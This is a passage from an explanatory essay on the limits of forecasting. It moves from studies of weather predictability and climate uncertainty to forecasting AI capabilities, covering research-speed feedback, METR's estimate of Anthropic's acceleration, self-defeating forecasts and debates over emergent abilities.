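The returns were already diminishing within this range. Zhang and colleagues infer from their curves that halving today's starting error would gain about two days. If every further halving gained two more, a tenfold reduction would gain 6.6 days, but the experiment gave only three to five. They fitted the growth of error with the equation

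dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε)

Here ε is the energy of the error as a share of its maximum. The constant a is the growth rate of errors in large weather systems, and b is the error that thunderstorms and other small-scale processes keep adding. Solving for the time it takes an error to grow from ε₀ to some unacceptable level ε₁ gives

T = (1/(a + b)) ln[ (aε₁ + b)(1 − ε₀) / ((aε₀ + b)(1 − ε₁)) ]

With b above zero, the term aε₀ + b can never fall below b, so T levels off as ε₀ shrinks. If b were zero, T would grow without limit, as in simple chaos. Zhang and colleagues put a starting error of one ten-billionth into the fitted equation and got almost the same curve as for their smaller differences. By that estimate, further improvement would gain only hours or even minutes.

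The limit is much shorter for small features. It is under 3 days for features smaller than 200 km, under 5 days for those smaller than 400 km and under 10 days for those smaller than 1,000 km. These figures are for single forecasts of the weather at a given moment. Ensembles and forecasts of averages can have longer skill horizons.

Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022), in *The transition from practical to intrinsic predictability of midlatitude weather*, reduced the error in smaller steps and reached a similar result. They ran ICON, a German weather model, for 12 dates between October 2016 and September 2017, with 100%, 50%, 20%, 10% and 0.1% of present-day starting uncertainty. ICON's 40-km grid is too coarse to show individual thunderstorms, so they represented the storms partly with random numbers. With starting uncertainty cut to 0.1%, forecasts stayed useful 4 to 5 days longer, and nearly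 all of that gain came from the cut to 10%.

With present-day uncertainty, errors grew mainly in large-scale winds, and thunderstorms became the main source of error only after that uncertainty was reduced by 90%. The butterfly effect, the rapid spread of tiny errors from small scales to large ones, therefore has little influence on the average forecast today. Durran and Gingrich (2014) likewise suggest that large-scale errors in the starting data may often limit regional forecasts. Nobody could have found the intrinsic limit by extrapolating from the errors in today's forecasts, because at present-day error levels the atmosphere looks like simple chaos, in which each halving of the starting error extends the forecast by a fixed amount of time.

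### Skill beyond 30 days in hindsight

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) challenged the two-week limit using GraphCast, a neural network trained on decades of past data to predict the weather without solving physical equations. Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast from 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020. They compared each forecast with the actual weather over the next 14 days, calculated which small changes to the starting data would reduce the error, made those changes, and repeated the process many times. The changes were about as large as typical errors in such data.

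Adjusting the starting data cut the squared error at day 10 by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim also fitted the starting data to 32 days of later weather. In these hindcasts (forecasts of past weather), the correlation stayed above 0.6 until day 27.5 and remained statistically significant until day 33.

Vonich and Hakim argue that if small-scale errors ruined every forecast after two weeks, no starting state should have done this well. They think the simplest explanation is that small-scale errors affect large-scale weather only weakly, and that the atmosphere is predictable at large scales for at least a month.

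But Vonich and Hakim chose the starting data using the 32 days of weather that followed. All 27.5 days of useful skill fall within that period, and the significant correlation lasts only one day longer. An adjusted start may be closer to the true state of the atmosphere, or it may steer an imperfect model toward an outcome the researchers already knew. To distinguish these explanations, they ran Pangu-Weather, a different machine-learned model, from the adjusted starts. Its four-day error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of the shortfall is due to differences in the data the two models accept, but Vonich and Hakim conclude that the adjustments partly correct GraphCast's errors. Adding the average of all 732 adjustments to every start reduced the error by only 1% to 2%, so nearly all the improvement was specific to each case. The researchers acknowledge that they have no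 way to find such starting states in real time.

They also define the limit differently, as the lead time beyond which adjusting the starting state no longer reduces the error. This shows whether there is a starting state that produces a good forecast. Lorenz's limit concerns how close a forecaster would have to get to the true state, and a month-long hindcast can succeed even if no forecaster could get that close.

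### Models without butterflies

A further objection is that machine-learned models leave out the process that is supposed to cause the limit. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) gave six of these models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, starting states that differed by a thousandth of present-day uncertainty. In a 2.5-km version of ICON, which can represent large thunderstorms directly, the energy of the differences grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly where it was raining. None of the machine-learned models reproduced this growth. In some, the differences grew at the same slow rate however small they were. In others, including GraphCast, rounding errors made the differences grow quickly at first. In two of the models, this fast growth disappeared on a different type of processor.

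They then reduced the starting differences from 100% to 0.1% of present-day uncertainty and ran the models for 45 days. ICON's forecast range leveled off at 12 to 13 days. Pangu-Weather's kept increasing with every reduction, which would imply that the weather is predictable indefinitely. Selz and Craig consider the physics-based result more reliable. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models designed to produce ensembles and found that they also did not reproduce the fast early growth of differences at small scales well.

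Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace both the accuracy of such models and their missing butterfly effect to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They tested this on Lorenz's simplified equations for the atmosphere, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A neural network trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted those variables about seven times more accurately than a network trained on the full data. It had learned the average effect of the fast variables without their rapidly growing errors. But its errors grew at only about an eighth of the true rate.

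The true rate is known in the toy atmosphere, and the network that forecast best there would have given a badly wrong estimate of the intrinsic limit. GraphCast's accuracy is therefore only a weak reason to trust what it implies about the real atmosphere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also caution that a machine-learned model is not necessarily wrong just because it disagrees with a physics-based one.

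Nobody can rerun the real atmosphere with a small change, so every estimate of its intrinsic limit comes from a model. Successful real-time forecasts show that the limit is at least as long as their lead time, but only a model can give an upper bound. Lorenz (1982), in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, used both kinds of evidence and concluded that ten-day forecasts could become as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time, which is roughly the improvement that followed. Estimates of the upper bound have varied with the model and with how much error researchers think makes a forecast useless. Vonich and Hakim cite earlier physics-based experiments in which errors leveled off at 17 days in the midlatitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. Zhang and colleagues expect small errors to grow faster in better models, which would make their own two-week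 estimate slightly too long.

The evidence for some limit near two or three weeks is still strong, because physics-based models with different designs and resolutions show a similar limit and there is a known mechanism for it. When Zhang and colleagues repeated one pair of runs with an American 3-km model, errors grew much as they had in the European one. But these models share much of their physics, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a direct test would be.

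### Why climate can be projected when weather cannot

Forecasters can predict climate decades ahead, even though they can predict daily weather only two or three weeks ahead, because climate is a set of statistics. They can predict that Chicago will be warmer in July than in January without being able to predict its temperature next July 10. The height of the sun, an outside condition, changes the whole range of likely weather, so the forecast for July doesn't depend on the order in which each day's weather comes.

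Lorenz (1975) distinguished two kinds of climate prediction. Predictions of the first kind start from the present state and follow how climate statistics will change, such as whether next winter will be colder than normal. They depend on parts of the system that change slowly. If the surface of the Pacific is unusually warm now, it will probably still be warm in a month, which shifts the odds for the weather. The initial state eventually stops being useful for prediction, but Lorenz saw no reason for a single cutoff. He suggested that yearly averages might be predictable two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year averages twenty years ahead but not a hundred.

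Predictions of the second kind are about how the statistics of weather would differ under different outside conditions, such as Lorenz's example of a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Errors in today's weather data hardly matter for these predictions, because they describe the whole range of weather and not the order in which it occurs. But they are conditional. As Lorenz noted, such a prediction becomes a forecast of the future climate only when someone adds a forecast that carbon dioxide will double, and no weather model can supply that.

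Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton measured how much these different unknowns matter in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions* (2009). They used temperature projections from 15 climate models, each run under three scenarios for future emissions, and split the total variance at lead time t into three parts:

total variance = V + M(t) + S(t)

V is internal variability, the natural fluctuations that would occur even if outside conditions stayed the same. Hawkins and Sutton estimated it by fitting a smooth curve to each projection and measuring the fluctuations around the curve. M is model uncertainty, the spread among different models' projections for the same emissions. S is scenario uncertainty, how much the average projection changes with the choice of emissions.

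They treated internal variability (V) as constant, while model uncertainty (M) and scenario uncertainty (S) grow with lead time, so each source's share of the total uncertainty changes. For global average temperature, internal variability matters most in the first years. Model uncertainty is then the largest part for several decades, and scenario uncertainty dominates by the end of the century. In a single region, such as the British Isles, internal variability is larger and remains important for longer.

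Total uncertainty grows throughout, but so does the expected warming. Uncertainty is smallest relative to the warming some decades ahead, after the warming has risen above natural fluctuations and before the emissions scenarios have moved far apart. A climate projection for the 2040s can therefore be more informative than one for the next few years. Better models can reduce M, and better data on the present state of the oceans can reduce the effect of V for perhaps a decade. Climate science can do little to reduce S, because S depends on what people decide to emit.

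## Whether AI capabilities have an intrinsic forecasting limit

Nobody has measured an intrinsic limit for AI forecasts in the way that meteorologists have for weather. There is, however, a general argument that one exists:

1. Progress in AI depends partly on discoveries that nobody can know about yet.
2. Small differences in the present state of the field can grow into large ones.
3. Forecasts change the behavior of the people they describe.

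If these effects are strong enough, even a forecaster with complete data and the best possible methods would eventually do no better than a baseline. All three premises are true to some degree. How much the effects limit forecasts of dangerous capabilities depends on their size and on what the forecaster is predicting.

### Discoveries that nobody has made

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument that discoveries cannot be predicted. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow, so nobody can predict the parts of history that depend on future knowledge. A sufficiently detailed prediction of a discovery would already contain the discovery. For example, someone who could have described in 2020 how to train a reasoning model, in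 enough detail to know that it would work, would have invented reasoning models then.

Even in a deterministic world, a perfect simulation of every AI researcher could predict next year's ideas only by producing them this year.

But Popper's argument is about predicting the content of a discovery, and a forecaster may only need to know roughly how often discoveries come and how much they help. Farmer and Lafond extrapolated the costs of 53 technologies without knowing what inventions would lower them, and their forecast errors grew with lead time roughly as their formula predicted. Popper also accepted predictions of what would happen under stated conditions.

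Some of the ideas that outside forecasters lack have already been discovered but are kept secret. When METR assessed the pace of research at Anthropic in 2026, the company redacted "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Not having that information is a practical limit on outsiders' forecasts rather than an intrinsic one, because the company already has it.

A year's total AI progress is easier to predict when it comes from many independent discoveries. Suppose there are 100, and the benefit of each has a standard deviation equal to its average. The standard deviation of the year's total is then about 10% of its expected value. With only four discoveries, it would be 50%. Reasoning models look more like the case with four discoveries, since one idea changed the rate of improvement on many tests at once.

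### Averages and first crossings

Climate averages can be predicted even when daily weather cannot, and something similar could be true of AI. It is probably easier to predict the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index two years from now than which company's model will achieve it, or whether that model will be unusually good at virology.

Averages should help less in forecasting AI than in forecasting climate, for two reasons. First, the climate stays within a range that outside conditions largely determine, so an unusually cold year has little effect on the average 20 years later. AI capabilities don't return to a normal level after an unusually good year, because researchers keep what they have learned. Second, a safety planner usually needs to know when the *first* model will cross a capability threshold, and one model could cross it a year early even if the average of 50 models followed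 its trend perfectly.

### Where the comparison with weather fails

The main parts of a weather or climate forecast each have a rough counterpart in AI.

| Weather or climate | AI |
|---|---|
| Starting state, such as today's temperature, pressure and wind | Measured capability of current models, including unreleased ones |
| Forecast model | Scaling law or fitted trend |
| Outside conditions, such as carbon dioxide | Compute, money and regulation |

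Weather and AI forecasting differ most in their models. A physics-based weather model solves equations that hold every year, whereas a trend in AI scores only summarizes the past. Epoch AI fitted seven kinds of curve to capability data, including a straight line, lines with breaks, a quadratic and an exponential. No accepted theory of AI progress determines in advance which curve to use. Different curves can fit the same data about equally well and still give very different forecasts for five years later.

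AI also has no equivalent of the paired runs that meteorologists use to estimate the intrinsic limit. A developer can train a small model twice with different random numbers and compare the results, but nobody can rerun the whole field from 2017 with one paper missing. Rival companies are a poor substitute because they start from different places and copy each other. Without repeated cases or paired runs, researchers can't reduce the starting error step by step and see whether the useful lead time levels off. They therefore have no measurement like those for weather to support a claim that AI has an intrinsic limit of, say, three years, or a claim that it has none.

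Finally, AI progress affects the outside conditions that drive it. More capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for more compute, whereas this week's weather has almost no effect on next year's carbon dioxide. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration comes from adding companies together. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share of it rises, even if neither company's growth rate changes.

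### How feedback makes small differences grow

AI that speeds up AI research is the clearest way for small differences in capability to become large ones. Let x be capability, measured in something like effective compute, and let x′ be the rate at which it increases. In ordinary exponential growth,

x′ = x

and the percentage growth rate is constant. If better AI also makes research faster, the percentage growth rate rises along with x. A simple equation for this is

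x′ = x²

which has the solution

x(t) = x₀ / (1 − x₀t)

where x₀ is the starting level. A field that starts at 1 reaches 10 by t = 0.9, while one that starts at 1.05 reaches about 19. The 5% difference has become about 90%. Under ordinary exponential growth it would still be 5%.

The leader stays ahead here, unlike in a chaotic system, where the two paths cross repeatedly and it eventually makes no difference which one started ahead. Both fields follow the same curve, one of them 0.048 time units earlier. A forecaster who measured the starting level 5% too low would be badly wrong about the level at t = 0.9, but only 0.048 units off about the date of reaching any given level. If one unit were two years, that would be five weeks. The equation breaks down at t = 1, when x becomes infinite, so growth would have to slow before then. But there is no limit of Lorenz's kind, because for any earlier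 date a precise enough measurement would give a forecast as accurate as anyone wanted.

Feedback of this kind would still shorten warnings. In the field that starts at 1, going from 1 to 2 takes 0.5 units of time, but going from 5 to 10 takes only 0.1. If a precursor appeared at half the dangerous level, the warning time would therefore depend heavily on how far the feedback had already progressed.

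A more serious problem is that nobody knows the equation. Suppose x′ = x^p, where p measures the strength of the feedback, and x starts at 1 in every field.

| p | Level at t = 0.1 | Time to reach 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.103 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 1.105 | 2.3 |
| 1.5 | 1.108 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.111 | 0.9 |

At t = 0.1 the levels differ by less than 1%, which would be very hard to detect with current tests, but the times to reach 10 differ almost fivefold. This is a practical limit, because more data would eventually reveal p, but much of the lead time would be gone before the data clearly distinguished the curves.

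The value of p depends on how fast AI's contribution to research grows relative to the difficulty of finding new ideas. Cotra roughly estimates what it would take for AI to double the pace of progress. Training compute and better algorithms both contribute to capability, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast as before. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labor and compute for experiments. If these are about equally important, the speed-up in algorithms is the square root of the speed-up in labor, so labor must speed up by a factor of four to nine. Researchers then use up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the doubled pace might take a factor of about ten. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve.

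A doubling of the pace would therefore not be enough to prove runaway growth. If AI gave researchers only a one-time boost, progress would speed up and then gradually slow again. For p to be above 1, AI's help must keep increasing fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of research.

### Evidence from Anthropic and Google

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, is the most detailed public evidence on whether this feedback has begun. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and analyzed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free.

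The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Progress that used to take two years would take about 18 months at 1.3 times the old pace and 8 months at 3 times.

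Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same pace of progress before and after. Adding the unreleased internal models makes that explanation much harder to defend, and raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9. A forecaster with only public data might therefore have expected progress to return to its old pace.

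METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below 50%, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

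software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If both inputs grow by the same factor, compute accounts for 45% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Even if the company buys the compute because of AI's productivity, it still has to pay for it. The feedback would therefore depend partly on budgets, and regulators could slow it by restricting compute.

Outsiders can't settle this because of Anthropic's redactions. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which are much of what they would need to estimate p. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the public has to take that finding largely on trust.

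Anthropic was also unsure how much AI was speeding up its own research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the company's August report. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. People with private data thus disagreed about a threshold even when assessing existing models rather than forecasting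 future ones.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own AI research and development in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model published in October. AI was automating some parts of the work, but humans remained involved. However, in an interview published on November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

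Both statements could be true. AI might be doing much of the work but only offsetting the growing difficulty of finding ideas, or the situation might have changed in the weeks between the two statements. A general remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a formal assessment, although Google was assessing itself. Anthropic may also be further along, which would fit METR's lower figure for all developers combined.

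Benchmark scores may also exaggerate the feedback. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converted scores on the Epoch index into task time horizons and compared them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The size of the gap depends on an uncertain conversion. But feedback works through real research, and METR measured progress only on well-specified tasks.

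This is good evidence that progress sped up at one leading company and moderate evidence that AI was the main cause. It is only weak evidence about p, because estimating p would require seeing how the pace keeps changing as AI improves, and METR's public estimate compares just two periods.

### Forecasts that change what people do

A forecast of dangerous AI may lead people to prevent it, whereas a forecast of rain has no effect on the rain. Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the prophecy that helped cause the death of Oedipus's father by leading him to abandon his son. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety measures could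 catch up. If companies did so, forecasts of rapid progress could turn out wrong because people had believed them. The same forecasts could also attract investors and speed up progress.

A forecaster can sometimes allow for how people react to a forecast. Suppose people take more precautions as the published probability p of a threshold crossing rises, so that the true probability is 0.8 − 0.6p. A published forecast of 50% is then correct, since 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. At least one such self-consistent forecast always exists if the true probability changes continuously with the published one.

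Safety policies, however, often call for an abrupt response. Suppose a developer will pause training if the published probability is 50% or more, and the chance of a crossing is 10% with a pause and 90% without. Any forecast below 50% is then too low and any forecast of 50% or more is too high, so no published probability can be correct, however much the forecaster knows. This limit is intrinsic, but it applies only to a published forecast of what will actually happen. The forecaster could still privately give the developer a correct conditional forecast that a crossing is 90% likely if training continues.

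Conditional forecasts are harder to score. If the developer pauses after a warning, nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise, so the most useful warnings are the least likely to be recorded as successes. The problem probably grows with lead time, since a warning given three years ahead leaves much more time to react than one given three weeks before the end of a training run.

### A perfect scaling law with an unknown budget

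Imagine a forecaster who knows exactly which capabilities any amount of training compute will produce, but doesn't know how fast compute budgets will grow. Suppose budgets could grow at any rate between 3.2-fold and 8-fold a year, the lowest and highest of Todd's figures for revenue. Next year's largest possible budget would be 2.5 times the smallest. A dangerous capability that appears at 1,000 times today's compute would arrive in 5.9 years at the slower rate and 3.3 years at the faster one, so the forecaster would still be uncertain about the date by more than two and a half years.

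The conditional forecast, which predicts capability from compute, has not reached a limit. All the remaining error is what Hawkins and Sutton call scenario uncertainty, and whether it is practical or intrinsic depends on why the forecaster doesn't know the compute budget. If the company has already ordered the chips and is keeping the order secret, the limit is practical, and a disclosure rule would remove it. The limit is still partly practical if the company will set its budget next autumn based on its revenue, because a good revenue forecast would narrow the range of possible budgets.

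The limit on forecasting an AI company's training budget would be intrinsic if the budget depended on something nobody can know yet, such as a discovery that makes a much larger training run worthwhile. It would also be intrinsic if the company's board planned to read the published forecast and cut the budget whenever the forecast looked alarming. Forecasts of next year's budgets are probably limited more by secrecy and ordinary ignorance, since companies have to arrange chips, buildings and electricity well in advance, but most decisions about budgets five years ahead have not been made yet.

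## Emergent capabilities: real jumps or effects of the score

A forecaster who knew every future compute budget would still have to work out which abilities that compute will produce. Scaling laws predict a model's loss fairly well, but some abilities stay near zero as models grow and then seem to appear all at once. If a dangerous ability behaved like this, ordinary tests of today's models would not show that it was coming. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether these jumps are real changes in the models or result from how the tests are scored.

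### The original claim

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper argues that such an ability therefore could not have been predicted just by extrapolating from the smaller models. It collects dozens of examples in which performance stayed near chance over a wide range of training compute and then rose steeply.

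One example was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. Small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or about 2 × 10²² operations of training compute. Another example was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while some trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

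A jump can mislead experts, as happened with a third test, Word in Context. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on it. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and they proposed trying a different design. PaLM, a later model with the same general design and about eight times the compute, scored above chance.

Wei and colleagues already saw that scoring might be part of the explanation. On six of the tasks, they measured the loss on the correct answer, and it improved even among small models whose scores were near chance. But they could not tell from this improvement at what model size the score would rise.

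### Smooth progress and a steep score

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the researchers' choice of score. Suppose a task takes n steps, the model gets each step right with probability q, and the steps are independent. If the test gives credit only when every step is right, then

success rate = qⁿ

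On a 20-step task, a per-step accuracy of 0.80 gives a success rate of about 1%, 0.90 gives 12%, and 0.95 gives 36%. The table shows five invented generations of a model, each making half as many errors per step as the one before.

| Generation | Accuracy per step | Success on all 20 steps | Chance that a 100-task test shows no success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.004% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.2% | 31% |
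| 3 | 0.90 | 12% | Under 0.001% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 36% | Practically zero |
| 5 | 0.975 | 60% | Practically zero |

The model improves steadily here, since its error rate halves with each generation. But someone who sees only the pass rate on 100 tasks would probably record 0%, about 1%, 12% and 36%, and might well describe the ability as emerging in the third generation. Because the test has only 100 tasks, the lowest score above zero is 1%, so the test can't distinguish the first generation from a model with no ability.

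Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. With exact-match scoring, the ability seemed to jump. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens (the pieces of text a model produces one at a time) had to change to make them correct, the improvement was gradual. They also kept exact-match scoring but added many more questions, and even the smallest model scored above chance.

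They also looked at jumps that other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of these jumps appeared under two scores, exact match and a right-or-wrong mark on multiple-choice questions. With so many combinations of task, score and model, a few jumps would also appear by luck. They then created jumps on purpose in image-recognition models by giving credit only when a model classified every image in a set correctly.

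According to Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, Schaeffer thought people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable emergence. The paper is more cautious and allows that some jumps may be genuine. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the paper fully dispelled the idea of emergence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

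### When only the whole chain counts

In many dangerous tasks, partial success is of little use. An intruder who completes 19 of the 20 steps needed to steal a file doesn't get the file. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) make this point against the mirage argument in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, writing that the measure that matters for policy may be "fundamentally discontinuous." For someone defending a network, the rise from 1% to 36% in the table is a real change in danger, even though per-step accuracy improved smoothly.

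But a steep jump can still be predictable. A forecaster who measured per-step accuracy in the first two generations, and expected errors to keep halving, would have correctly predicted the 12% and the 36%. Using the smoother score gives forecasters earlier warning of the jump, but the jump is still real. To the extent that surprises come from pass-or-fail scoring, they reflect a practical limit on forecasting.

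The forecast of per-step accuracy has to be very precise, because small errors compound over many steps. If the forecaster expects 0.95 and could be off by 0.02 either way, the success rate over 20 steps could be anywhere from 23% to 54%. The average can also hide a bottleneck. Suppose a model gets 19 steps right 99% of the time and the remaining step only 1% of the time. Its average accuracy is 94%, which would suggest a success rate of about 30%, but the true rate is 0.8%. If a new technique fixed that one step, the success rate would jump to over 80%, which a forecaster could not have predicted from the average.

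All-or-nothing scoring can also make a model look safer than it is. An attacker with a 1.2% chance of getting into any one target has a 69% chance of getting into at least one of 100 similar targets. If the attacker can retry each failed step once without getting caught, per-step accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.96, and the success rate against a single target rises from 1.2% to 44%. For attacks that are easy to repeat, a model therefore becomes dangerous at success rates so low that a test with 100 tasks could easily miss them.

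### Measuring success rates near zero

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to forecast the pass rate itself by measuring it much more finely. Their method has a model attempt each task until it has passed once or twice, or has made about 100,000 attempts. If the second pass comes on attempt 50,000, the estimated success rate is 2 in 50,000, or 0.004%, which an ordinary test would have recorded as zero.

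They trained two series of models, from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and used all but the largest to predict the success rate of the largest. If the loss on each token of the answer follows a scaling law, and a capable enough model would always get the answer right, the success rate should be

P = exp(−cN^(−α))

Here N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants fitted to the smaller models. Taking logarithms twice turns this into a straight line, log(−log P) = log c − α log N, which is easy to extend. They refined the method by fitting each question separately and using the loss on the correct answer to help with questions the small models almost never passed.

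The forecast success rate for writing short computer programs was 5.987%, and the actual rate was 5.990%. This was the most accurate of four forecasts; two others were too high by about 2% and 3% of the true value, and the forecast for guessing films from emoji was too high by 19%. The forecasts also reached only a short way ahead. Each model's training data grew in proportion to its size, so the largest model used only about 2.6 times as much compute as the next largest. Every actual success rate was 6% or lower, so the experiment tested forecasts of the start of the rise, not the steep part.

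At least five of another eight tasks, which required models to follow unusual patterns in a prompt, did not fit the straight line. Performance on those tasks improved faster and faster compared with the formula, a pattern Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence. They could fit a curve to it afterward but did not predict it. They also proved that a chain of steps can't cause this acceleration if each step follows the formula, because the slowest-improving step eventually limits the whole chain. They suggest that a model may contain several separate mechanisms for the same task. A slow-improving mechanism accounts for most of the performance in small models, and a faster-improving one overtakes it as models grow. In that case, a curve fitted before that point would reflect only the slow mechanism.

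Running a task a very large number of times suits tasks that a computer can check, such as capturing a flag in a cybersecurity exercise. It would not work in a biology laboratory, where nobody can run 100,000 attempts. Where it is feasible, it makes lower success rates measurable, but a second mechanism could still succeed too rarely to detect until shortly before it takes over.

### Smooth scores that are still hard to predict

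Switching to a continuous score does not always make performance easier to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examined multiple-choice tests using five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, it measured how closely the score tracked training compute. When the score was the probability a model assigned to the correct answer out of everything it could have written, the correlation with compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions on ARC Challenge, a science exam. That share fell to 40% when the score counted only the probability on the listed options, as multiple-choice scoring does, and it fell further when each answer was marked right or wrong.

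Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to forecast because it depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. If the other 0.6 is spread evenly over three wrong options, each gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it all goes to one wrong option, the model answers incorrectly. A forecaster therefore needs to predict the probability of each wrong answer on each question, and errors in these predictions do not cancel out over a whole test. The Brier score is continuous, but using it hardly helped because it also depends on the wrong answers. This limit is also a practical one, since researchers can measure the probabilities on wrong answers. However, these varied by several orders of magnitude for a given probability on the correct answer, so extrapolating them may be difficult.

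Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found jumps that remained when they used continuous scores. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 tasks. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On eight tasks, scores improved steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and school math problems in both languages, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. A loss of 2.2 means the model typically gives the next token a probability of about 11% (e^(−2.2) ≈ 0.11).

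On the two exams they also tracked the probability of the correct answer, and it began to rise at the same point. The Brier score improved earlier, but only because the models were becoming less confident in their wrong answers. Before the threshold, they did no better than 0.75, the score for giving each of the four options a probability of 25%. This may also explain some of the smooth curves in the 2023 paper, which used the Brier score to make jumps disappear.

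Snell and colleagues also found that performance on MMLU and a test of everyday knowledge still jumped when measured with a continuous score. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures of a small model's output, including word length and vocabulary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a claimed jump remains when researchers change the score, the questions or the prompt, and whether they can find a mechanism inside the model that explains it.

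Scaling laws predict loss well, so a known loss threshold would be very useful to a forecaster. But Du and colleagues located theirs from models that had already crossed it. Their result could help someone predict when a second developer will reach an ability, but not when the first one will. The second developer would also need similar training data, because losses on different collections of text are not directly comparable.

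### Bringing the jump forward

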